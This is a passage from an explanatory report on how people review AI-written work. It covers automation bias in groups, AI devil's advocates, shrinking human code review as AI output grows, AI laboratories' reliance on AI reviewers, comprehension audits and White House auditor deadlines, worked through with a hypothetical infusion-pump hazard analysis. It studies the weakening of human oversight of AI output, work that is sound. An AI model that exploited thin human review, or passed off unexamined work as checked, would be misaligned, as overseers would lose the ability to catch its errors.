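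The match may be a coincidence, since some cases were harder than others and members influenced each other. But the calculation shows a danger in two-person reviews. Every disagreement is a tie, so if the team follows the draft in a tie, one engineer's objection can never change the result.

Groups sometimes overruled the program, and when they were right to do so, they were more confident in their answer than individuals were. Chiang and colleagues suspect this happens when one member has a strong opinion. In one chat, a member leaned towards the program's prediction that a defendant would reoffend. Another objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was committed as a juvenile, and the group changed its answer.

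The comparison was not perfectly random, because 22 of the 93 individuals were meant to join a group but could not find partners in time. The participants were also strangers with no legal training. Still, with 92 groups, this experiment is much larger than the other one.

### Groups that followed the AI less

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues had master's students solve 19 logic puzzles with what looked like an AI chatbot. The researchers had scripted its answers, 13 right and six wrong, and made the first nine right to build trust. Each student first answered privately and stated how confident they were. Then 22 students consulted the chatbot on their own, while the rest worked in groups of four.

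The groups showed less automation bias than individuals, which Natali and colleagues measured as how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Groups also solved more puzzles, getting 75% or 79% right depending on when they saw the chatbot's advice. Individuals got 69% right, about the same as the chatbot's 68%.

The evidence on groups is very limited. The text mentions six groups, but the statistics fit seven, as does the reported average of 2.71 women per group. Even seven groups would have had only 42 chances in total to follow a wrong answer from the chatbot, and fewer than 42 counted, because the measure includes only puzzles that a group had right at first.

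The two experiments also differed in ways that could explain their opposite results:

| Feature | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting reoffending | Logic puzzles |
| AI's accuracy | 57% | 68% |
| Private answer before the AI's advice | No | Yes |
| What counted as following a wrong AI | Any final answer that matched the AI's | Only a change from a right answer to a wrong one |
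| Groups | 92 groups of two or three, online | Six or seven groups of four, in person |

The results disagree partly because the experiments use different measures, so the same behaviour could look bad in one and good in the other. A group that would have been wrong without advice and gives the same answer as the program counts as over-reliant in the reoffending experiment, but doesn't count towards automation bias in the puzzle experiment.

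The tasks probably matter too. A student who sees the rule behind a logic puzzle can show it to the others, who can check it. Nobody can prove over chat that a defendant will reoffend, so a group that runs out of arguments may turn to the program. The private answers may also have helped, because each student had taken a position before the chatbot gave its answer. The AI's accuracy is a less likely explanation, because the chatbot was right more often than COMPAS and gave reasons, both of which should have made groups follow it more.

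The pump review involves both kinds of question. Engineers can check whether the alarm stayed silent in a test, much as students can check the answer to a puzzle. Judging whether key bounce is likely enough to need its own safeguard is more like predicting reoffending. At a meeting, it therefore helps to turn an argument about likelihood into a question the engineers can answer by looking something up or measuring it, such as how long this keypad's contacts bounce.

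### Whether to talk before seeing the AI's answer

Natali and colleagues also varied when the groups saw the advice. After members answered privately, some groups saw the chatbot's answer at once and had two minutes to discuss it. Others talked for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the chatbot's answer and had one more minute to talk.

| Correct answers | Saw the AI first | Talked first |
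|---|---|---|
| Private answers, combined by confidence | 58% | 50% |
| After talking, before the AI's advice | Not applicable | 58% |
| Final answer | 79% | 75% |

The groups that talked first showed less automation bias, but they also held on to more wrong answers when the chatbot was right. Natali and colleagues suggest that early discussion can entrench a group's opinion. They prefer showing the chatbot's advice before the discussion, as long as everyone has already answered privately.

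The final scores only weakly support that preference. If the groups that saw the AI first had given two more wrong answers out of 57, their lead would have almost disappeared. The groups that talked first started from a lower score and improved by 25 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, although they had half as long to discuss the advice.

In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) used the talk-first order with 128 pairs choosing the best of ten travel routes. Partners chose privately, discussed their choices, saw an AI's advice and then decided together. The final decisions were 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the private ones, depending on the type of task. That gain combines the effects of discussion and advice, and no pairs used a different order for comparison.

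The pairs could also be too sceptical of the AI. When the travel information gave ranges and probabilities instead of exact figures, they chose the best route 51% of the time. The AI was right in two tasks out of three, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

For the pump, it is still better on balance to discuss the engineers' own findings before the AI's. The engineers can add hazards from the AI's draft afterwards, but if they start with its rows, they could run out of time to discuss hazards it omits.

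### Asking a colleague for a second opinion

An engineer who doubts one row may not need a meeting. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested a simpler remedy, a second opinion, in three online experiments. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw the opinion of another person who had judged the same review without the AI.

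When the second opinion appeared on every review, people followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Even with peers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. At those rates, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two thirds of the time. In another experiment, two of the four versions of the second opinion made people less accurate. Believing the opinion came from a person rather than another AI made no significant difference.

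Someone who disagrees with an AI draft is useful only if their objections are often right. Lu and colleagues chose some peers because they often disagreed with the AI, but these peers disagreed mostly because they were bad at the task. Judging from the published agreement rates, they were right about 42% of the time, compared with 72% for the peers who usually agreed. Participants also saw only the peer's verdict, without reasons, so they had little basis for choosing between the peer and the AI when the two conflicted.

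In the last experiment, people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Among those who asked at least once and got opinions from the better peers, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who couldn't ask. Under-reliance did not rise significantly. However, this result rests on 31 people whom the researchers matched with others afterwards. The statistical tests seem to treat each answer as if it came from a different person, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

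Only about a third of the people who could ask for a second opinion did. They asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance. The pump company could therefore encourage engineers to consult a colleague about doubtful rows, but it should not replace required checks with consultation, because an engineer who thinks "the user presses the wrong key" is complete will see no reason to ask.

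### Colleagues and machines that disagree

Groups may rely less on an AI if their members think differently. In the reoffending experiment, Chiang and colleagues used earlier answers to estimate how strongly each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. In 13 groups, members differed clearly in how these factors affected their predictions. Those groups followed the program 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79, but were no more accurate. Chiang and colleagues caution against concluding much from so few groups. The result also may not apply to teams whose members differ in their knowledge of pump failures rather than their opinions about race and charges.

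A company can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group favours. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that this can improve decisions, though sincere dissent works better. People often argue unconvincingly for a position they don't hold, and they may worry that the group will reject them. The researchers gave the role to a language model because it has no place in the group to lose.

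Groups again predicted reoffending. Each member made a private prediction, saw an AI's prediction and joined a discussion. In the discussion, a language model argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority of the group. In some groups it only asked questions at the start, and in others it also replied to what people said.

| What the devil's advocate did | Effect on the group's use of the AI |
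|---|---|
| Argued against the AI and replied to members | Significantly better at accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones |
| Asked opening questions about the AI's prediction | Marginally fewer rejections of right predictions |
| Argued against the majority, with or without replies | No significant effect |

The best version helped mainly with the kinds of defendant that the AI had learned from. The researchers had deliberately left most Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the training data, and the AI's accuracy on them was 48%, compared with 66% overall. The devil's advocate therefore helped least with the defendants the AI was most likely to misjudge. It ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably argue better, though it might also be better at talking people out of correct answers.

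People who worked with that version made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A company that asks its engineers whether the challenges were helpful may therefore drop a method that works. For the pump, the experiment suggests that it is better to question the draft than the colleague who defends it. An AI tool could ask what would have to fail for the alarm to stay silent, and the engineers could then look for evidence of that failure.

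Junior staff have another reason to keep quiet. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups, each with three people in senior roles and one in a junior role. In one arrangement, an AI regularly raised its own counterarguments. In another, the junior could also send the AI private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own.

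The AI's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. Having the AI relay the junior's objections increased participation, but juniors felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied. Lee and colleagues studied how people experienced the discussion, not whether they decided correctly. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior said of a similar AI, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Some seniors found that AI less useful over time.

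Relaying objections through an AI could also make them easier to dismiss, since mammography panels recalled far fewer women when only an AI had flagged the scan. The pump company would do better to have junior engineers submit their findings in writing under their own names, before they know what their seniors think.

### Hearing a fact without using it

Getting everyone to speak may not be enough. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five each chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member knew only some of the facts, and those favoured Myloria, but all the facts together favoured Eldoron, so a group had to pool its information to find the best choice.

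Some groups had an AI facilitator, which drew in quiet members and kept track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. But only 23% of them chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the unaided groups and 30% of those with a human facilitator, though these differences could be due to chance.

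The groups had often mentioned enough facts to make the right choice. If the groups with the AI facilitator had added up the good and bad points they raised, 63% would have picked Eldoron. Their decisions followed the facts about Myloria, the city they had favoured from the start, much more closely than the facts about the other cities.

No AI gave advice about the cities, but a plausible draft could have a similar effect by giving all the engineers the same first impression. Even if someone mentions the silent alarm and everyone hears it, the group may still approve the row. The company therefore needs to know what the group did with each finding, and minutes that record only who spoke would not show that.

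### A procedure for the meeting

The pump company could run the meeting as follows:

1. Before the meeting, each engineer writes down which rows they accept or reject, what is missing, and the evidence for each finding. Nobody sees the others' judgments until everyone has submitted their own.
2. The decision owner lists every difference, including any hazard that only one person raised, and puts those that could cause a death at the top.
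3. The person who raised a finding explains it first. The group then discusses the evidence. The AI draft does not count as evidence for its own claims, and no AI tool may break a tie.
4. Anyone who wants to drop a finding gives a reason, which goes into the record with the evidence for it. Without a reason, the finding stays.
5. If the engineers still disagree, they stop trying to reach a consensus. The decision owner decides and records why.

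The final step removes some of the pressure to let the AI settle the matter because the engineers, unlike the groups in the reoffending experiment, can move on without agreeing. It also leaves one person responsible if a dangerous draft passes, in line with Naumov and Tao's theorem. The decision owner should speak last, since engineers may otherwise defend whatever they think the owner wants.

Researchers have tested only parts of this procedure:

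| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Written judgments first | Used in experiments, but not tested on its own | Participants answered privately in the puzzle and travel experiments, but no comparison group skipped this |
| Engineers' findings before the draft's | Tested in a few groups | Talking first reduced automation bias in the experiment by Natali and colleagues, with no clear effect on accuracy |
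| A list of unresolved differences | Inferred | Groups studied by Alsobay and colleagues mentioned facts but often failed to use them |
| No AI tie-breaker | Inferred | Chat logs show groups using the AI this way, but nobody has tested a ban |
| A reason for every dropped finding | Inferred | The same problem of unused facts |
| Final decision by the decision owner | Inferred | A theorem about responsibility, which does not address accuracy |
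| Optional AI that questions the draft | Tested on another task | It improved groups' use of AI predictions about reoffending |

A meeting of four people that spends ten minutes on each of six differences takes four hours of staff time, on top of the 20 hours for the checks. The company can save some of that time by settling simple differences in writing. In the two-person version of the review, the second engineer is the decision owner and would settle every disagreement in their own favor, so a qualified manager should decide any disputed row that could involve a death.

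The list also covers only what somebody has noticed, so the meeting is unlikely to catch key bounce if nobody wrote it down beforehand.

### The air-in-line alarm at the meeting

Suppose the first row on the list is about air in the line. The draft claims that an audible alarm makes further protection unnecessary. The engineer who traced the draft's claims has rejected the row because the test log shows that the alarm stayed silent in two of 40 runs. The engineer who searched for missing hazards has accepted it, and remembers somebody unplugging the speaker on the day of those runs.

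Under the procedure, the draft doesn't count as a vote, because its claim is the one in dispute. In an ordinary meeting, somebody might point out that the AI had read the same log and found no problem, and the group would treat that as two against one and move on. Here, the second engineer can have the finding dropped by showing that someone unplugged the speaker, but the log doesn't mention that, so the finding stays.

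The second engineer then proposes ten new runs. If the alarm fails in one run out of 20, as the log suggests, it would still sound in all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The group would need 59 successful runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%. They might instead agree to make the pump stop automatically when it detects air. But the engineer who listed hazards before reading the draft asks whether the speaker failed or the sensor missed the air. If the sensor missed it, the pump would not stop either.

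Nobody at the meeting knows the answer, and the engineers disagree about whether finding out is worth a delay. The decision owner makes this entry:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Finding | The alarm stayed silent in two of 40 runs |
| Reason offered for dropping it | Someone may have unplugged the speaker, but there is no record of this |
| Unresolved difference | Whether to delay the release to find the cause |
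| Decision | Row rejected. The release waits until a test shows whether the speaker or the sensor failed |
| What could change the decision | Evidence that the sensor detected the air in both silent runs, and an automatic stop that works when the speaker is unplugged |

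## Reviewing AI-written code and safety assessments in technology companies

A hazard analysis describes a product at one moment, but engineers keep changing the software afterwards. Suppose the pump company's final analysis includes key bounce and relies on the software to prevent it from causing errors by waiting 20 milliseconds after each key press for the contacts to settle. Months later, an engineer asks an AI tool to make the keypad respond faster, and the tool cuts the wait to 5 milliseconds. All the tests pass because their simulated key presses never bounce. On a keypad whose contacts take longer to settle, one press can again register twice. Whoever approves this one-line change also removes the protection, probably without opening the hazard analysis.

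Software companies are a good place to study these approvals because their systems record every change, comment and signature. They also show what happens when AI tools produce more drafts than people can read.

### How a change gets from an AI tool to release

Code review used to look more like the pump company's meeting. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to 1976, when Michael Fagan introduced formal inspections with assigned roles, a moderator and a meeting. Later research found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone, and written comments on a shared screen gradually replaced the meetings.

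*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes the modern review process at Meta, the owner of Facebook, which is typical. The person proposing a change, often called a pull request, writes a summary and explains how they tested it. They then choose one or more reviewers, or a whole team, whom the system notifies. Reviewers ask questions and suggest corrections. Once at least one reviewer accepts the change, it goes on to further testing and then to users.

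This process assumes that the author understands the change. When an AI tool writes the code, the author may have typed only a request. Each of the others involved can then reasonably believe that somebody else has done the careful reading:

| Person or tool | What they check in the keypad change | What can go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who prompted the tool | The keypad feels faster and the tests pass | The code itself, because a reviewer will read it |
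| The assigned reviewer | The changed line does what the summary promises | Why the wait was 20 milliseconds, because the author must have looked into that |
| The team that owns the keypad code | Nothing, until a member opens the notification | Everything, because any colleague could answer |
| An automated reviewer | Common bugs and security flaws | The link to the hazard analysis, unless the company supplies that document |

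### Naming one reviewer at Meta

Authors at Meta often send a code change to a whole team because they don't know who on the team is the best reviewer. Rigby and colleagues suspected a bystander effect, with each member leaving the change to the others. In spring 2023 they ran an experiment with 12,500 authors. For half of them, the system added no one to changes sent only to a team. For the other half, it also named one person, picked at random from the three reviewers its software ranked highest.

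Naming a person as the reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%. That measure counts only the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer or being reviewed. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that the named reviewers rushed. Changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than before, although one developer had worried that the new assignments would delay other work. Meta then adopted the system for every change sent only to a team.

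This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from random assignment among people doing their real jobs. But Rigby and colleagues measured speed and viewing time, not how many errors the reviewers caught. A named reviewer who opens the keypad change a day sooner may still see nothing wrong with it. The result also doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the delay. When a reviewer is named, the team doesn't have to work out who knows the code, which could shorten the wait even if every member felt fully responsible.

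The strongest influence on the software's ranking of reviewers was how long a candidate had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes, which accounted for about a third of the model's predictive power. Having written changes to the files in question accounted for only 5%. Such a system tends to pick someone used to the author's work. That helps with speed, but for the keypad change the pump company needs someone who knows why the wait is there.

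Authors have similar preferences. In another experiment, with 28,000 authors, Meta's software ranked less busy reviewers higher. Authors chose the top suggestion for 20% of changes instead of 30%, passing over people who had time but lacked the expertise.

### Twice the output, with fewer human comments

AI tools have since made the shortage of reviewers much worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of changes per engineer merged into the company's shared code.

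The average developer's output doubled, from 21 proposed changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when about 90% of changes were labeled as AI-written. The company also had more active developers, so its total number of changes rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5.

Over the study, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review went the other way, from about 19% to 84%. If these percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, every 100 changes in early 2025 had become 310 by April 2026, as follows:

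| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People at the company commented on more changes than before, but they also approved about three times as many without comment, and about nine times as many changes had no human reviewer. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. This suggests that reviewers could give only a fixed amount of careful attention, even as the amount of code grew.

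A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, since many changes are fine. But the median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more to find fault with.

### What a steady share of reverts can show

The most reassuring result is that reverts declined slightly as a share of all changes. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble. If weaker review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, the share of reverts should have risen, so the finding is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

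It can't show that review works as well as before. Suppose a share d of proposed changes contains a serious defect, reviewers catch a share c of those, and developers later revert a share r of the bad changes that get through. The share of changes that end in a revert is then

d × (1 − c) × r.

If 10% of changes have a defect, reviewers catch 60% of those, and developers revert half of the rest, then 2% of all changes are reverted. If reviewers caught only 40% and developers reverted only a third of the rest, the revert share would still be 2%, but the share of changes that were defective and stayed in use would double from 2% to 4%. The revert share could also stay flat because AI tools introduce fewer defects than people do, or because automated reviewers catch what human reviewers used to.

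Developers might well revert less often now that an AI tool can write a fix in minutes. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all changes per developer grew 1.8 times. Without records of reported problems, they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found that developers who merged an AI-labelled change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But that test covers only the same author's later work in the same part of the code base, so it misses fixes by anyone else.

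They also found that changes with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This means that developers seldom labelled reverts as AI-written, not that they undid AI-written changes less often.

Although the share of changes that were reverted held steady, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times. Releasing more good changes in the same month does not help a patient who receives a tenfold overdose. The keypad change might never appear in these statistics, because the fault could go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues warn that reverts do not capture hidden defects or incidents.

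### Review depth and approval speed elsewhere

A larger study found a similar decline in comments, which makes it less likely that the one company was unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

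Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. The clearest drop was for 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of those changes, down from about 50% in early 2024.

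By June 2026, reviewers wrote 46% as many comments per line on ordinary changes as in early 2024, and 36% as many on changes with traces of AI. But the typical regular contributor was also submitting 2.8 times as much code, which suggests that reviewers wrote at least as many comments in total as before. The drop per line may therefore not be a sign of neglect. This estimate is rough because it multiplies different kinds of average, but it agrees with the flat number of commented reviews at He's company.

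Reviewers do scrutinise AI-written code. At He's company, AI-labelled changes drew 9% more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. He and colleagues take this as a sign of more engagement, though some of the extra time was probably spent waiting in a queue. The changes did not go through more rounds of correction, but Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which AI-generated changes needed more rounds than human-written ones.

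Kamalı and colleagues also cite research in which reviewers with an AI assistant reported more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. An engineer using one might write five comments on variable names in the keypad code and not question the 5 milliseconds. A company that judged reviews by the number of comments would count this as an improvement.

### Choosing the changes that people must read

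If careful human attention is limited, a company has to decide where to use it. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, to set targets for depth of review as well as output, and to keep track of code people no longer read.

The pump's hazard analysis already shows which code needs careful review. The company could mark all code that serves as a protection in the analysis, such as the code for the wait after a key press. Any change to marked code would need a named reviewer, who would open the relevant row of the analysis before reviewing the change. The software could block the merge until that person approved it, just as it can lock an AI draft.

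Suppose the engineers propose 300 changes a month and 5%, or 15, touch marked code. Five reviewers could cover those 15 if each commented on three a month, as the median reviewer did at He's company. The company could let automated checks handle more of the remaining 285. The weak point is that code affecting dosing in a way nobody has noticed would not be marked, so the company should also have people read a random sample of unmarked changes.

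Nobody has tested this arrangement. Meta's experiment supports naming a person, but only as a way to get an answer sooner.

### How AI laboratories review their own work

The companies that build the most capable models rely heavily on AI-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar statements from two competitors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the share at 80%, and Google put it at 75% of new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, added that engineers approve the AI-generated code.

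Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work instead of typing code. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website.

That is evidence about results, which a policy statement doesn't provide. The test was hard, because all of those bugs had got past the checks in use at the time. The share is close to the 35% of missed errors that a second engineer would catch under high dependence. But the figure doesn't include false alarms, and engineers ignore a reviewer that raises too many. The test also used past code, so nobody had to decide whether to believe the warning.

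The larger problem is that the test concerned mistakes by people. Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching what its engineers had missed, but Claude writes most of the new code, and an AI reviewer may be worse at noticing the kinds of errors the same model tends to make. The result therefore supports adding an automated reviewer to human review much more than replacing human review.

Anthropic uses Claude to evaluate work as well as to write code. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged this from session records, counting a session as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections from the user. Automation bias can inflate such a score, because a user who misses an error doesn't correct it, and the session may then look like a success.

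Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. Claude has certainly improved, which probably explains much of the decline. But staff would also intervene less if they had stopped looking closely at its work, and some staff at these companies say they have. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

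A person's approval of AI work may be weak evidence that they understand it. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. It defines "leading" as completing most of a task while a person supervises the AI, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding what they approve. They found no leading AI laboratory that publishes any measure of how well its staff understand AI output.

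The same gap affects decisions about risk. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed published proposals for when a laboratory should pause or add safeguards. Most of the triggers are features of the model, such as a dangerous ability or signs that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A few newer proposals limit computing power or the pace of development. None of the proposals requires the people responsible to show that they understand the work before it can continue.

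### What outside reviewers can see

An outside reviewer could notice what insiders no longer do, but only with enough access. The certificates, standards and promises that Bodkin and colleagues describe differ widely in this respect:

| Form of outside review | What the reviewer examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 certificate, which Anthropic and OpenAI both hold | Whether the company has processes for managing AI | Whether staff understand the systems they build |
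| AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations | The AI system, its data and its documentation | It does not require access to the underlying code, the development process or the staff |
| Evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit | Much of what an employee can see | The promises do not include testing what staff understand |
| Longer audits that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 | Systems, processes and interviews with staff, over several months | The interviews cover how processes work, not whether people can explain their own work |

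Bodkin and colleagues propose what they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, perhaps 90 minutes long, where the team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the company must pause any release that depends on it until somebody can.

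The auditors can examine a random sample of projects. If a share f of the company's projects would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Nine audits give a chance of about 92% if a quarter of projects would fail, but it takes 22 to reach 90% if one in ten would.

The method fits the keypad change well. An auditor would ask why the wait had been 20 milliseconds, and an engineer who had only read the summary could not answer. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to read more carefully when they know such a meeting may happen, and earlier experiments on accountability give this some support.

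But no company has tried the audits yet. A team could also understand its work thoroughly and still miss a hazard. Because only one person on the team needs to know each answer, the audit would not show whether the reviewer who signed off understood the change. The pump company could fix that by putting the questions to whoever approved it.

### The deadlines for safety teams and auditors

Six American companies have now promised to bring in outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 they signed an accord with the White House that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It set no dates. In December, after a meeting with government officials, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the deadlines that Stan (2026), in *White House says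 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
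| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board check whether the company has kept to the accord |

The White House says the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors are to "monitor model safety", a broader wording that leaves unclear whether they will examine how people review AI-written code and risk assessments or only the finished models.

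The dates also leave little time for the auditors' work to influence the first board review. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December and holds the committee meeting by 31 January gives the auditor a month at most. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 comprehension audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, after two weeks of learning how the company works. An auditor who starts at the end of December may have no minimum standards to check the company against until the end of January. According to Stan, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

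The accord assigns each duty to an internal team, an auditor or a board committee. That division could still go wrong in the way the keypad review did. The internal team may expect the auditor to find what it misses, the auditor may rely on the team's reports, and the committee may feel reassured because both exist. The companies also choose and presumably pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that the strongest protection would be mandatory audits by auditors the laboratory does not choose.

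## Measuring whether the reviewers catch errors

The number of reviews the pump company completes doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors, because two engineers can sign a hazard analysis without noticing any of its errors. The rate at which reviewers agree with the AI doesn't show this either. If three of the 60 rows in a draft are wrong, an engineer who catches all three agrees with 95% of the rows, while one who signs without reading agrees with 100%. The agreement rate also doesn't change if the draft omits key bounce, because there is no row to agree or disagree with.

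Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires knowing where the errors are. The company can plant errors for this purpose, as researchers did in the nurses' simulated medicine rounds.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have long done this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues say in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The system records every hit and miss, and under EU rules, screeners who score too low need extra training.

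Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these fakes with their results in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. The scores help identify better screeners, but overestimate how many real threats they catch.

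Scoring one person reliably also takes a lot of data. About 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, and reaching it took an average of 214 fake threats per screener. The pump company will never show one engineer that many seeded errors in a year, so it should use the results to improve the review, not to rank or punish engineers.

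Planted targets can also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, adding planted targets raised the share of real ones found from 68% to 76%. In another, students looked for both a T and an O, and when every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Similarly, engineers who often see seeded errors about alarms may get better at checking alarms without becoming more likely to think of key bounce.

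Seeded errors are not a proven substitute for a second reviewer. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared having two people each read simulated scans against having one person read them with many planted tumours mixed in. The single readers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were not convincingly better at telling scans with tumours from scans without.

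### Choosing and hiding the errors

The pump company should seed both wrong claims and missing items. To seed a wrong claim, it can change a row to contradict evidence in the project folder, for example by stating that an alarm sounded in every test. To seed a missing item, it can delete a genuine hazard or cause. Good sources for these errors include mistakes the AI tool made in earlier drafts and faults found after older pumps went on sale.

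*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends that independent experts settle the right answer for each test case. The test also needs some rows that the experts have confirmed are correct, because otherwise an engineer could get a perfect score by rejecting every row. Even a careful test covers only the kinds of error that its designers thought to include.

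Reviewers may do much better when they know they are being tested. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted, and none reported recognising one. They missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%.

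Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the rarity of cancer in ordinary work, where it appeared in about 1% of cases, compared with 50% in the laboratory. It may also have mattered that the participants knew they were in a study. *Blind testing in firearms* raises the same concern about forensic analysts, who usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory addresses this by giving analysts mock cases that look like ordinary ones. The pump company should likewise tell its engineers that some drafts contain seeded errors, but not which drafts or how many.

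The planted mammograms could not affect a patient, because Evans and colleagues used fictitious names and blocked official reports. A hazard analysis needs similar protection, or a seeded error that everyone misses could end up in the released version:

1. Someone who is not reviewing the draft makes a copy, adds two or three errors and keeps a list of them.
2. The engineers review the copy and submit their findings under their own names.
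3. The person with the list scores the findings and restores the original rows before the review meeting.
4. An engineer checks the restored rows, which nobody has reviewed yet.
5. The software blocks release until every item on the list has been restored and checked.

The company could avoid these steps by testing engineers on old pumps, but they would then know it was a test.

### Scoring each engineer and the team

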